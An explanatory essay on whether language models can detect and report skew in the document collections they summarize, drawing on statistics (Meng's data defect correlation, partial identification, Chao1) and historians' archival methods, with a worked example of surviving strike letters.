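# Can a language model report the skew of its own sources when it summarizes a corpus?

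## What skew in a corpus is and what reporting it would involve

People now use language models to summarize large collections of documents that they will never read themselves. A summary can be accurate about every document and still give the reader a wrong picture if the collection is lopsided. Suppose a historian gives a model 100 surviving letters about a factory strike, 90 by managers and ten by workers, and asks what people at the factory thought had caused it. In their letters, 81 of the managers blame outside agitators, while the other nine managers and all ten workers blame a wage cut. The model writes, "Most correspondents attributed the strike to outside agitators, while a minority pointed to a wage cut." It links both claims to the letters that support them, and every link is correct. But the historian has learned mainly what the managers thought, even though most people at a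 factory are workers.

The 100 letters are the corpus, the set of documents that a model receives or retrieves to summarize. The target population is everything the reader wants the summary to describe, including documents that were lost, never collected or never written. Skew is a systematic difference in make-up between the corpus and the target population. It arises from a selection rule, the process that determined which documents entered the corpus. For the strike, suppose that all the letters went to a mediator whose papers later burned. The company had filed copies of what its managers sent, but few workers kept copies. An outside list is a record, made independently of the corpus, that shows what the population contained. Here it could be the mediator's register of incoming letters, if it survived the fire. A coverage statement is the part of a summary that describes what the sources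 cover, what they lack and how that may affect the conclusion.

### Three gaps between the strike and the reader

Material can drop out at three points. The collection gap is the difference between the target population and the corpus. For example, 400 letters might have reached the mediator, of which 100 survive. The retrieval gap is the difference between the corpus and the documents that a search system passes to the model. The writing gap is the difference between those documents and the finished summary. It occurs when a model leaves out the workers' letters or adds a claim that no letter contains.

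The usual checks on a summary concern the writing gap. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) uses a typical definition of faithfulness, under which the source must state, strongly imply or logically entail every claim in the summary. A second rating counts how many of the source's main points the summary includes. The strike summary does well on both, since its claims follow from the letters and it includes both explanations. Attribution, the practice of linking each statement to the document that supports it, does not reveal the skew either, because the links can lead only to letters that survived. According to *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same is true of longer reports, where correct citations show that sources support individual claims but the report can still reach a misleading conclusion.

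The retrieval gap arises in systems that search before they write. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a search query, retrieves the closest passages and gives them to the model, which answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a fixed pipeline, whose designer sets the order of the steps in advance, from an agent, in which the model decides at run time whether to search, for what and how often. A research agent runs many searches and then writes a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces its behavior to three actions: a search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts; a fetch, which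 opens one page; and a stop. The opened pages are the evidence for the report. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a commercial version, in which users can edit the research plan, limit the search to chosen websites, and afterwards review the sources used and a history of the run.

Searching can add its own skew. If the managers wrote "strike" and the workers wrote "turn-out", a search for "causes of the strike" that matches exact words will return mostly managers' letters. Tang and colleagues name paraphrase as the weakness of exact matching. Xiao and colleagues describe how a research agent can make the skew worse. An early document on one side leads the agent to similar queries, which return more documents on that side, and the search may end before it finds any counterevidence. Yu and colleagues likewise list heavy reliance on early or prominent sources among research agents'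 typical errors.

An auditor can measure the retrieval gap by comparing the documents an agent opened with all those it could have opened. Xiao and colleagues do this with a pool of candidate documents fixed beforehand, and they note that the pool is neither the whole web nor the truth about the question. This kind of audit cannot measure the collection gap. Tang and colleagues write that an agent chooses what to retrieve "but never what exists to be retrieved". They were referring to search indexes that engineers build before the agent starts work, but the point applies even more strongly to documents that no longer exist, such as a burned letter.

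### Representative of what?

Calling the 100 letters "unrepresentative" has no definite meaning until someone says what they are unrepresentative of. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, found uses of "representative" that range from "typical" through "in the same proportions" to "inclusive", all variations on the idea that one thing can stand for another. When the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed representative sampling in 1895, he hoped for a miniature of the whole population, but no sample can be a miniature in every respect at once. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman avoided this problem by applying the word to the sampling method instead of the sample. In the theory that grew from this work, a statistician who knows each member's chance of selection can correct for unequal chances.

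That solution is not available for the letters, because they weren't sampled with known probabilities. A fire and filing habits determined which ones remain. Most of what people ask models to summarize wasn't sampled with known probabilities either. *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* (2022) defines a corpus as a large, principled sample of texts designed to represent some domain of language, but nobody designed the folder of surviving letters. The remaining option is to compare the corpus with a population that someone has named.

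Whether a corpus is skewed depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose the register shows that 120 of the 400 letters came from managers and 280 from workers. The corpus is good for a historian studying how managers explained the strike to the mediator, since 90 of the managers' 120 letters survive. It is badly skewed for a historian studying what everyone who wrote to the mediator believed. To learn what the whole workforce believed, even the full 400 letters would not be enough, because people who write to mediators may differ from people who do not.

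Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, accordingly treat representativeness as "a relational property". It depends on the sample, on the population and on the particular finding that a researcher wants to carry over from one to the other. Only features that could alter that finding have to match. A writer's position in the factory plainly bears on whom the writer blames; the color of the ink does not. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022), in *Corpus Representativeness*, reach a similar view from linguistics. They hold that nobody can judge a corpus apart from a research goal, and that the judgment is a matter of degree. (Numerical measures of that degree exist, but they need something to compare the corpus with.)

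So skew is not always a defect. Sikorski and colleagues discuss an argument from epidemiology that an unrepresentative sample is sometimes better because it includes enough members of a rare group to study. A historian comparing the two sides' reasoning could usefully read 50 letters from each, even though no population of letters is split that way. Skew does harm when readers assume the mix shows how opinion was divided.

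A larger corpus does not correct skew either. *Representativeness in Corpus Design* puts defining the target population and choosing a sampling method ahead of sample size. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, gives an example from public health. In early 2021, a survey of Facebook users in the United States gathered about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of roughly 1,000 people a week that followed standard survey practice came close to the official figure. Likewise, adding another thousand letters from the company's files would make the historian more confident in the wrong answer.

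### Four tasks

To report the skew of its sources, a model needs four abilities, and having one does not guarantee having the next.

Noticing a skew is the part most easily confused with something simpler, which is noticing an imbalance. A model that counts the writers will find an imbalance of 90 managers to ten workers. But if managers had also sent 90% of all the letters the mediator received, the corpus would have the same proportions as that population. To notice a skew, the model needs grounds for thinking that the population's proportions are different, and it can't settle that from the letters alone.

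Naming the direction of the skew means working out which way the conclusion leans, which here is toward the managers' explanation. This requires some idea of what the missing writers would have written. If the workers had also blamed agitators, the summary's main claim would still stand, even though the corpus would be just as short of workers' letters.

Estimating the size takes arithmetic, and the arithmetic takes data. In the corpus, 81% of writers blame agitators. The register puts managers at 120 of 400 writers, or 30%. Nine in ten surviving managers' letters blame agitators and none of the surviving workers' letters do, so if the lost letters resemble the surviving ones within each group, the share across all 400 is

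0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.27.

The majority view's share falls from 81% to 27%. The assumption about the workers is the weak point, because ten letters represent 280, and workers who kept copies may have been unusually committed to the strike.

The remaining task is to report skew without being asked. A historian who already suspects that the letters are skewed can ask about it, but one who doesn't will see only what the summary contains. Research on a related problem suggests how much asking can matter. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a model given questions with false assumptions explicitly challenged none of those assumptions under an ordinary prompt. When instructed to point them out, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the questions that had nothing wrong with them. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, did even worse, with rates of 76% and 78%. Skewed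 sources are a different problem, and stronger models may well do better, but a test of skew reporting also needs sound corpora for comparison. If a model warns of skew whenever someone asks, its warnings are weak evidence that it can detect skew unless it also gives no warning about a sound corpus.

### What the model has to work from

A model's ability to do this depends on what it receives along with the documents. If it receives only the 100 letters, it can draw on them and on what it learned in training about strikes and company archives. It can count the writers and report that few are workers. It may also infer from its training that workers probably wrote more letters than survive, but it can't confirm that for this strike from the letters alone.

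A model can infer more about skew when it has provenance data, which records who made a document and when, who kept it and how it reached the corpus. Some working systems already keep part of this record with each document. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a RAG pipeline that stores authorship and timestamps when it indexes a document and passes the source, address and date to the model along with each passage. For the letters, the useful entry would be a note that 90 of them came from the company's filing cabinets. A model can infer from that note how the letters were selected and the likely direction of the skew, but not how many letters are missing.

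To count what a corpus is missing, the model needs a list of texts from outside the corpus. Linguists who build a corpus begin with something similar, a sampling frame, which *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* defines as an itemized list of all the texts available for sampling. The mediator's register serves the same purpose after the fact, but it omits any letter the mediator forgot to log and everyone who never wrote. A research agent can't recover the burned letters, but it might be able to find a scan of the register on a library's website.

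A model can have information about a corpus's coverage and still use it incorrectly. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of test questions that list the same facts but describe the list's coverage differently. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and supplies a list of titles without the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is no. If it holds the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if the list is a complete index of the main track only, because the question was about every track. In tests of three families of models, the models often treated a list as complete when its description only implied that it was partial, as a note about the company's filing cabinets would.

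### A coverage statement for the letters

With the letters, their provenance and the register to hand, a good coverage statement could run as follows:

> This summary draws on 100 letters to the mediator, 90 by managers and 10 by workers. The managers' letters survive as copies in the company's files. The mediator's register lists 400 letters, and workers wrote 270 of the 300 that are missing. The majority view described above, that outside agitators caused the strike, is therefore mainly the managers' view. If the ten surviving workers' letters are typical, about 27% of all the writers held it, compared with 81% of those whose letters survive. The sources do not show what people who never wrote to the mediator believed.

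Compare a boilerplate caveat, a warning so general that it would fit any corpus:

> These sources may be incomplete or contain bias, and may not reflect all perspectives. Please consult additional sources.

The caveat is true, but it would be equally true of the full 400 letters, or of a collection about another strike in which workers wrote nearly everything. The reader cannot tell from it whose letters are missing or which sentence of the summary to doubt. The longer statement links the missing letters to one claim and gives the assumption behind its estimate, so a historian who distrusts the ten workers' letters can discard the 27% and keep the rest.

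A model without the register or the provenance notes has to settle for less:

> Managers wrote 90 of these 100 letters. The letters do not show whether workers wrote less often or whether fewer of their letters survived. The majority view described above is mainly the managers' view.

This is still a good coverage statement because it is specific to the corpus and goes no further than the evidence supports. A figure such as 27% would make it look more informative, but without the register there would be no basis for that figure.

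## What the documents alone can reveal about missing documents

A reader cannot tell from the surviving documents alone how opinion was divided among everyone who wrote, unless they also know or assume something about how those documents survived. For example, two towns where opinion was divided differently could leave behind the same letters.

### Two towns, one corpus

In each of two towns, 1,000 people write to the council about a proposed bridge. In the divided town, 500 support the bridge and 500 oppose it. The clerk who files the letters likes the bridge and keeps 18% of the supporting letters but only 2% of the opposing ones, which leaves 90 supporting letters and 10 opposing letters. In the supportive town, 900 people support the bridge and 100 oppose it. The clerk there keeps 10% of each side's letters, which also leaves 90 supporting letters and 10 opposing letters.

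If supporters write the same kinds of letters in both towns, and so do opponents, the two surviving sets can match word for word. The summary "90% of writers supported the bridge" is then correct for the supportive town and wrong by 40 percentage points for the divided one, and nothing in the text shows which town the letters came from. A historian and a language model face the same limit, however well they read the letters. A model that warns of skew in 60% of its runs on the divided town's letters will also do so in 60% of its runs on the supportive town's letters, because the input is identical, so its rate of correct warnings equals its rate of false alarms.

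How often a view appears in what people see is proportional to its true frequency multiplied by its chance of being seen (Brundage, Little and You, 2024, *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*). For supporting letters, that product is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 in the divided town and 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 in the supportive town. For opposing letters, it is 0.01 in both. The corpus contains information only about these products, which many pairs of factors could give. Even if only 10% of writers had supported the bridge, a clerk who was 81 times as likely to keep a supporting letter as an opposing one would have left the same 90-to-10 split.

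Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) reach the same conclusion about customer ratings in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*. People with extreme experiences are more likely to leave ratings, and the paper shows that we cannot use the observed ratings to tell apart any two populations compatible with them.

More letters of the same kind would not help either. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which comes from studying a sample instead of everyone, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample grows. Telling the two towns apart is an identification problem. The letters are equally likely in either town, so a reader who starts out 70% sure that they came from the divided town should still be 70% sure after reading them all. The reader would need information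 from outside the letters to judge their skew.

### Facts that separate the towns

The argument assumes that the reader knows nothing beyond the letters and that the surviving letters contain no trace of the lost ones. If either assumption is false, the evidence may favor one possibility over another.

One useful kind of outside fact is how the letters were selected. A council minute might show that the clerk drew every tenth letter from the pile without opening it. The 90% support among the surviving letters would then be a fair estimate of support among all of them. Another is the makeup of the full set. A tally of 500 letters for and 500 against, made on the day they arrived, would show that support was 50% without any information about the clerk.

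Often the outside record covers something related to opinion instead of opinion itself, as the strike register did when its shares of managers and workers led to the estimate of 27%. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, set out when such a record is enough. In their example, researchers testing a pneumonia drug recruit severely ill patients with a probability of 70% and mildly ill patients with a probability of 30%, although the two groups are equally common among all patients. Researchers who know this can give the two groups' recovery rates equal weight. In symbols, where *Z* is the group and *S* = 1 means that a person is in the sample,

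P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | *Z*, *S* = 1) × P(*Z*).

The formula holds only if selection within each group is unrelated to the outcome. This would be true if a clerk filed letters by the writers' trades. But the clerk in the divided town chose letters by opinion, so even a perfect list of the writers' trades would leave much of the skew uncorrected.

### How far the missing documents could move the average

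Without facts of this kind, a reader can still say something about the population, provided the reader knows how many documents are missing. Suppose each document has a score for the view it takes, between a lowest possible value *L* and a highest possible value *U*. Let *u* be the share of the population that had no chance of being read, and let *m* be the average score of the rest. If the unreachable documents have an average score of *x*, the average for the whole population is

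(1 − *u*)*m* + *ux*.

Nobody knows *x*, but it must lie between *L* and *U*. The population average therefore lies between

(1 − *u*)*m* + *uL* and (1 − *u*)*m* + *uU*.

Xiao and colleagues give this interval for the documents that a research agent could never have opened. It is as narrow as the evidence allows, because the unreachable documents could all score *L* or all score *U*. Its width is *u*(*U* − *L*), so it grows in proportion to *u*, the share of documents that are unreachable.

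If the reachable documents average 0.4 on a scale from −1 (fully against a claim) to 1 (fully for it), and a fifth of all the documents are unreachable, the reachable ones contribute 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the overall average and the unreachable ones can add or subtract up to 0.2. The overall average is then between 0.12 and 0.52, so the documents lean toward the claim whatever the missing ones contain. If four-fifths are unreachable, the reachable ones contribute only 0.08 and the others can add or subtract up to 0.8. The overall average could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.88, so the reader can't tell which way the documents lean. For a reachable average of 0.4, the direction becomes uncertain once the unreachable share passes 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

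In 81 of the 100 surviving letters about the strike, the writer blamed agitators. Another 300 letters are missing, so between 81 and 381 of the 400 writers, or 20% to 95%, could have blamed agitators. The only reason to choose 27% from that range is the assumption that the lost letters resembled the surviving ones.

Such wide ranges have long put people off. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953, then abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski's work from 1989 onward revived the approach under the name partial identification, which means that the data are compatible with more than one value of a quantity. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), earlier researchers had tended to assume that they could either learn a quantity exactly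 or learn nothing of value about it. But a range of 0.12 to 0.52 is informative without being exact. A range of −0.72 to 0.88 is useful too, since it shows that any firmer conclusion must come from an assumption. Manski calls the temptation to make such assumptions without support "the lure of incredible certitude".

The bound does require a value for *u*, and the documents don't supply one directly. When *u* is unknown, Xiao and colleagues suggest trying a range of values. The result is a conditional statement, such as "these documents lean toward the claim unless more than 29% of the total are missing", which a model could put in a coverage statement without any outside list. (Their method for correcting the average when some documents are merely less likely to be read belongs with the discussion of scoring.)

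### Why a larger corpus need not help

The bound covers the worst case. For the actual error of an average taken from a non-random sample, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that is in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores across the population. Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between the score and a marker that is 1 for members in the sample and 0 for the rest. It is positive if high-scoring members are more likely to be in the sample, and close to zero if selection is unrelated to the score. The formula involves no assumptions about probability, because the right-hand side is an algebraic rearrangement of the left.

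In the divided town, a supporting letter scores 1 and an opposing letter scores 0. The surviving letters average 0.9 and the population averages 0.5, so the error is 0.4. The clerk kept a tenth of the letters, so the middle term is √(0.9/0.1) = 3, and *σ* is 0.5. That makes *ρ* about 0.27. In the supportive town *ρ* is zero, though the surviving letters are the same. Meng explains that nobody can estimate *ρ* from the sample alone, because every member has the same value, 1, for being included, and a value that never varies can't be correlated with the score. If *ρ* could be estimated this way, the formula would give the error, which is impossible to find without some knowledge of how selection worked.

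Suppose the clerk in the divided town keeps twice as many letters with the same preference, 36% of the supporting ones and 4% of the opposing ones. The corpus grows to 180 supporting and 20 opposing letters, but its average is still 0.9. The middle term of the formula falls from 3 to 2 and *ρ* rises from 0.27 to 0.4, so the two changes cancel out.

Even a tiny *ρ* can make a huge sample no more accurate than a small random one. Meng measures this by the size of the simple random sample that would give an equally accurate average. With a correlation of 0.05, a sample of half the population, or about 115 million people for the American electorate in 2016, is no more accurate than a simple random sample of 400. Using data from a large election survey, Meng also estimated the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it at about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million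 voters, or 1% of those eligible, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

The usual margin of error adds to the problem because it shrinks as the sample grows but is centered on the wrong value. A researcher who treated those 2.3 million answers as a random sample would miss the truth by about 76 standard errors, when most people regard two or three as conclusive. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A summary of 100,000 documents can lead readers to the same mistake if the number of documents is the only information it gives about coverage.

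A nearly complete corpus is an exception, because the middle term, and with it the error, approaches zero as *f* approaches 1. A blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), argues that a sample of 99% of a population gives almost no error even if selection was somewhat biased, while big samples that fall well short of that get little protection from their size. So it helps to know what fraction of the population a corpus contains, which can't be determined from the number of documents alone.

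### Estimating how much is missing

Under some conditions, a corpus contains evidence about how much is missing from it. The best-known method for estimating this comes from ecology, where observers never see every species in a forest. If they saw many species only once, they probably missed more than if they had seen each species several times.

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a number. For lost literature, a work counts as a species and each surviving copy as a sighting. The estimated number of works that once existed is

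works seen + (works seen once)² / (2 × works seen twice).

Suppose a library holds 60 works, of which 20 survive in one copy and 10 in two copies. The estimated total is 60 + 20²/(2 × 10) = 80, so about 20 works are missing.

The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose copies survive independently, and the number of surviving copies of each work follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, with the same mean *λ* for every work. The number of works with one copy is then *λ* times the number with none, and twice the number with two copies is *λ* times the number with one. In the example, *λ* is 20/20 = 1, so there should be as many works with no copies as with one. In reality some works are far more popular than others, and a standard inequality shows that the formula then underestimates the number of missing works, so Chao1 gives a minimum.

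Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, applied the method to medieval heroic and chivalric fiction in six languages. They counted 799 surviving works in 3,648 handwritten documents. Because 326 of those works survive in only one document and 143 in two, the method estimates that there were originally about 1,170 works, of which 68% survive (confidence interval 63% to 74%). An extension of the method calculates how many more documents would have to be found for every missing work to appear at least once. It gives an original total of about 40,600 documents, of which 9% survive. Survival differed widely by language, with an estimated 81% of Irish works surviving but only 39% of English ones.

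Nobody can count the lost books, so the main check is whether other methods agree. Historians who compared medieval library catalogues with surviving books had put overall survival at around 7% of manuscripts, close to the estimate of 9%. In *On the Transmission of Texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulated centuries of copying and loss. For French chivalric literature, they estimate that 40% to 50% of works and about 1% of manuscripts survive, while Kestemont and colleagues give upper limits of 54% and 5%. When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their simulated manuscripts, whose true losses they knew, it overstated survival by a factor of two. Many of the simulated works had almost no chance of leaving a copy, so the surviving works provided little evidence of them. This fits with treating Chao1 as a minimum for what is lost, and shows that the minimum can be far below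 the true loss.

The method requires copies to survive more or less independently. If a librarian threw out duplicates, many common works would survive in one copy and the formula would overestimate how many works were lost. The method also requires repetition. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses related models to estimate how much Gregorian chant is not yet in a database, which is feasible because scribes copied the same chants into many books. The formula can't be applied to the strike letters because each is unique, so none appears twice and the formula would divide by zero.

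When a corpus combines several collections, their overlap can provide the repetition. If one archive lists 60 strikers, another lists 50, and 30 names are on both, the second archive lists half of the first archive's strikers. If it also lists half of all strikers, there were 100, and 20 are on neither list. But people on one list may be more likely to be on the other, in which case there were more than 100. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that statistical models which fit the overlap equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They conclude that a researcher who cannot justify an assumption linking the people on the lists to the people on none should not publish an estimate. A language model's report of "about 20 missing" based on overlaps needs the same justification.

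These methods estimate how many works are missing, but not what was in them. Any number of the 20 works missing from the library, from none to all, could have been satires of knighthood. With 60 works surviving out of 80, *u* is 0.25. If the surviving works average 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1, the earlier bound puts the average for all 80 between 0.05 and 0.55. The true range may be wider, because Chao1 gives a minimum for the number of works. An estimate like this can show that a conclusion is less secure than it looked, but not in which direction to correct it.

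### Traces of particular lost documents

Documents sometimes contain evidence of others that are missing. A manager's letter that begins "In reply to yours of 4 March" shows that someone wrote to the manager on 4 March. If that earlier letter is not in the corpus, a reader can add it to a list of known losses. Gaps in a series of numbered letters also indicate missing documents, as do mentions of enclosures that are no longer with the letter. A language model is well suited to finding these losses because it can read every letter, list each reference to another document and check whether that document is present.

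Students of medieval texts have long relied on such traces. Kestemont and colleagues describe the older method of collecting allusions to lost works, for example in library catalogues, and note that it misses the many lost works nobody mentioned. Physical scraps also survive because people reused old parchment. Bookbinders strengthened spines with strips of it, and someone stiffened a bishop's miter with a piece of a Norse story collection. Camps and colleagues liken such fragments to fossils, because they prove that a manuscript existed even though most of it is gone. Scholars also compare copying errors. Manuscripts that share the same mistakes probably descend from a common ancestor, which is often lost.

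Unlike a count, a reply can reveal what a missing document said. If the manager goes on, "You are mistaken that the wage cut was the cause", the historian learns that the correspondent blamed the wage cut. Such evidence can distinguish the two towns. If supporters in the divided town had argued against letters that the clerk later threw away, the surviving letters would contain many more rebuttals than those from the supportive town, and a good reader might notice.

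However, the same selection that shaped the rest of the corpus also shaped these traces. The managers' replies mention the workers whom managers thought worth answering, and quote them as managers understood them. A worker who wrote to the mediator and got no reply left no trace in the managers' files. So a list of known losses is a minimum, like the Chao1 figure, and finding no traces is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

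### Can training supply the outside knowledge?

The argument about the two towns assumes a reader with no outside knowledge, and no language model is such a reader. Models have been trained on a large part of the internet, including histories of strikes, guides to archives and perhaps a study of this collection. Whether that matters in practice depends on what the training data contained.

The clearest case is when the model has learned a specific fact about the population. If it learned from a published history that workers sent 280 of the 400 letters, it can reweight the surviving letters just as it would if it had the register. A historian can also check the fact, as long as the model states it instead of only adjusting its conclusion.

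General knowledge of how collections form is less precise but more often available. Meng suggests borrowing from similar datasets. For instance, the state-by-state correlations Meng found in the 2016 election could serve as a plausible range for the same kind of survey in 2020. A model with information about how clerks in other towns treated unwelcome letters could estimate a range for the bridge letters in a similar way. Given that 1,000 people wrote, a correlation of zero would mean that 90% of them supported the bridge, a correlation of 0.1 would mean about 77%, and a correlation of 0.27 would mean 50%. The model could report that range and name the comparable collections it came from. The range would be a reasoned guess about this clerk that the letters could not confirm.

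Chen and colleagues tested a way for a model to narrow the range with evidence about the missing cases themselves. They studied customer service, where many customers leave no rating but the company has a transcript of every conversation. A language model reads each transcript and produces a rough measure of satisfaction. The researchers don't treat this measure as a substitute for the missing rating. They assume only that, among customers with the same true rating, the measure is unrelated to whether the customer left one. In experiments based on real customer-service dialogues, adding the model's measures made the range of possible averages about 89% narrower than using the ratings alone. But the model had a transcript to read for every customer who left no rating. The equivalent for the strike would be a mediator's notebook with a line on each letter received, which general knowledge about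 strikes can't replace.

Training doesn't give a model outside knowledge if the training data passed through the same filter as the corpus. Suppose the company's files are the only digitized records of the strike, and the three books about it all rely on those files. A model trained on this material will have learned that agitators caused the strike. The 100 surviving letters will agree with its training data, and the agreement will look like independent confirmation even though both come from the company's files. Similarly, if the clerk's preference shaped everything ever published about the bridge as well as the surviving letters, the two towns would produce the same letters and the same training data, and the model still could not tell the towns apart.

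The people who write the training data may add to the problem. Brundage and colleagues review evidence that people generally treat what they see as representative when they form beliefs. In laboratory studies, people struggle to adjust for a biased sample even when the experimenters tell them about the selection. Historians and journalists are presumably better at this, but much of what a model reads will pass on a skewed impression without mentioning the skew. Models may then amplify the skew. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, warns that models may give too much weight to information that was frequent or striking in their training data. The warning is based on earlier research, not on measurements of archive summaries.

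Disagreement between a model's training data and the corpus is therefore more informative than agreement. If the training data included the union's newspaper, which printed mainly workers' accounts, the model has reason to suspect that either the newspaper or the letters are unrepresentative, and knowing who controlled each source helps it work out how. When all the sources agree, the model needs to establish whether they were preserved independently. It can rarely do this from memory, because it usually cannot trace what it learned to a particular document, let alone to the archive that kept it.

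## How historians read gaps in archives

Historians seldom have a proper sample of documents, so they have developed ways to judge what conclusions a haphazard collection can support. The basic method is source criticism. Before relying on a document, a historian asks who made it, for whom and why, and why anyone kept it. For example, a manager writing to a strike mediator wanted a good settlement for the company, and so had a reason to blame outside agitators instead of a wage cut. The manager's letter is strong evidence of what managers told the mediator but weak evidence of why people stopped work.

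A corpus can pass this test letter by letter and still be skewed. In Monumenta Germaniae Historica's *Quelleneditionen und kein Ende?* (1999), a pair of lectures on editing historical sources, the medievalist Arnold Esch describes how historians widened the test. Scholars once used the Roman census of 1526–27 to check chroniclers' facts, such as whether a certain man was still alive. Later historians wanted to know what sort of people lived in a Roman district. For that purpose, a historian needs to know whom the record leaves out as well as whether each entry is accurate.

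### Accident and likelihood

Esch distinguishes two ways documents disappear. Some vanish by accident, in a war, flood or fire. Others were unlikely to survive from the start because nobody had a reason to keep them.

The Italian city of Lucca shows how badly uneven survival can distort a record. About 4,000 charters survive there from the twelfth century, when a town north of the Alps might have four. Even so, Lucca's notaries probably wrote about 20,000 charters a year, 500 times as many as survive, based on a notary's average output and the probable number of notaries in the city. The surviving charters are sales and leases of land. Owners kept these because they continued to prove title, while merchants had no use for a contract once the deal was done. Anyone who summarized only the surviving charters would conclude that people in this rich and lively city did little business except in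 land.

With 99.8% of the charters missing, the worst-case bounds described earlier would allow almost any answer about what Lucca's notaries wrote. Esch can still tell the direction of the record's skew, because it is clear why people kept land deeds.

The fire destroyed some of the strike letters by accident, and filing habits made some letters more likely to survive than others. A manager's letter was 21 times as likely to survive as a worker's (90 of 120 survived, against 10 of 280). Esch considers accident less of a threat to a historian's conclusions than unequal likelihood of survival, which fits Meng's formula. But an accident can still do harm if it destroys a whole block of records. A fire in the one room that held the workers' letters would skew the surviving collection as much as any filing system.

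Much was also never written down, because people saw no point in recording daily life and chroniclers overlooked those of low standing. Esch thinks historians can predict such omissions fairly well, can calculate the effect of records' unequal likelihood of survival only with difficulty, and can't calculate the effect of accident at all. Together, these three factors favor whatever was expensive, unusual, disputed or disastrous. A factory's archive may therefore hold more paper about a three-week strike than about ten years of ordinary work, and a summary of the whole archive would make conflict there seem constant.

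Readers often miss gaps in an archive because the surviving records look like a complete picture. Esch remarks that someone who found 100 barbers and one baker in a town's records would suspect a gap at once, but that few distortions are so absurd. Likewise, a model has no basis for flagging proportions that match its predictions.

### Four moments of silence

Esch starts mainly from documents that once existed. *Silencing the Past* (Trouillot 1995) traces the process from an event to its place in public memory and distinguishes four moments at which silences enter: the making of sources, archives, narratives and history "in the final instance".

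In the strike, the making of sources happened when only 400 people wrote to the mediator. Some of the other workers may have been unable to write, and others may have feared for their jobs. The making of archives happened when the company filed its copies and most workers kept none. The making of narratives is the historian's or the model's work of finding letters and choosing what to use, so it includes both the retrieval gap and the writing gap. History in the final instance is the significance that people later give the event. If the town comes to remember "the agitators' strike", the next historian will start from that phrase.

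This divides the collection gap into two parts, one that arose when the sources were made and a second that arose when the archive was made. Even if a model perfectly reweighted the letters against the mediator's register, it would correct only the second.

Trouillot also argues that an account of a strike has to include the workers' reasons and what they thought they were trying to achieve, in their own words or in paraphrase. Reporting that they were absent, or even that they agreed to stay away, is not enough, because they might have agreed to stay home if more than ten inches of snow fell. "A strike is a strike only if the workers think" they are striking. If that is right, the ten workers' letters matter more to the historian than their 2.5% share of the mediator's mail suggests, because they are the only direct evidence of what made the event a strike. A summary that presents them as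 a minority opinion about its cause misrepresents them even if every percentage is correct.

The four moments overlap in practice, and Trouillot offers them as tools for thinking, not as a description of how any particular account was made. Each account has its own mixture of silences, and the remedy varies. For a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, Trouillot only had to rearrange evidence already in the corpus. For the neglect of the revolution as a whole, he had no new facts to offer and instead compared what historians had written with what people at the time could imagine. For Columbus, sources and stories were plentiful, but their apparent agreement hid a history of conflict. A language model that reads every document closely might recover the colonel's story. The neglect of the revolution would be harder to detect, because the model would have to compare a whole literature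 with an event that the literature treats as minor.

### The people who kept the records

An archive also reflects the judgments of those who assembled it. Ketelaar (2001), in *Tacit Narratives*, coined the word "archivalization" for the conscious or unconscious choice to consider something worth archiving. People make this choice before they file anything, influenced by their society and culture. Esch reports that officials in Bern sorted out a mass of letters, interrogation records and accounts as "useless papers" but were slow to destroy them, and later historians found them extremely useful.

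The "tacit narratives" in Ketelaar's title are stories that record keepers build into an archive through its categories and labels. In the colonial archives of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, information about children appeared in secret political reports because officials saw contact between white children and local nursemaids as a danger. A researcher who looked only under "education" would have missed it. If the factory's clerk had filed the managers' copies under "Agitation", the label would have recorded a judgment of the strike before any historian read them.

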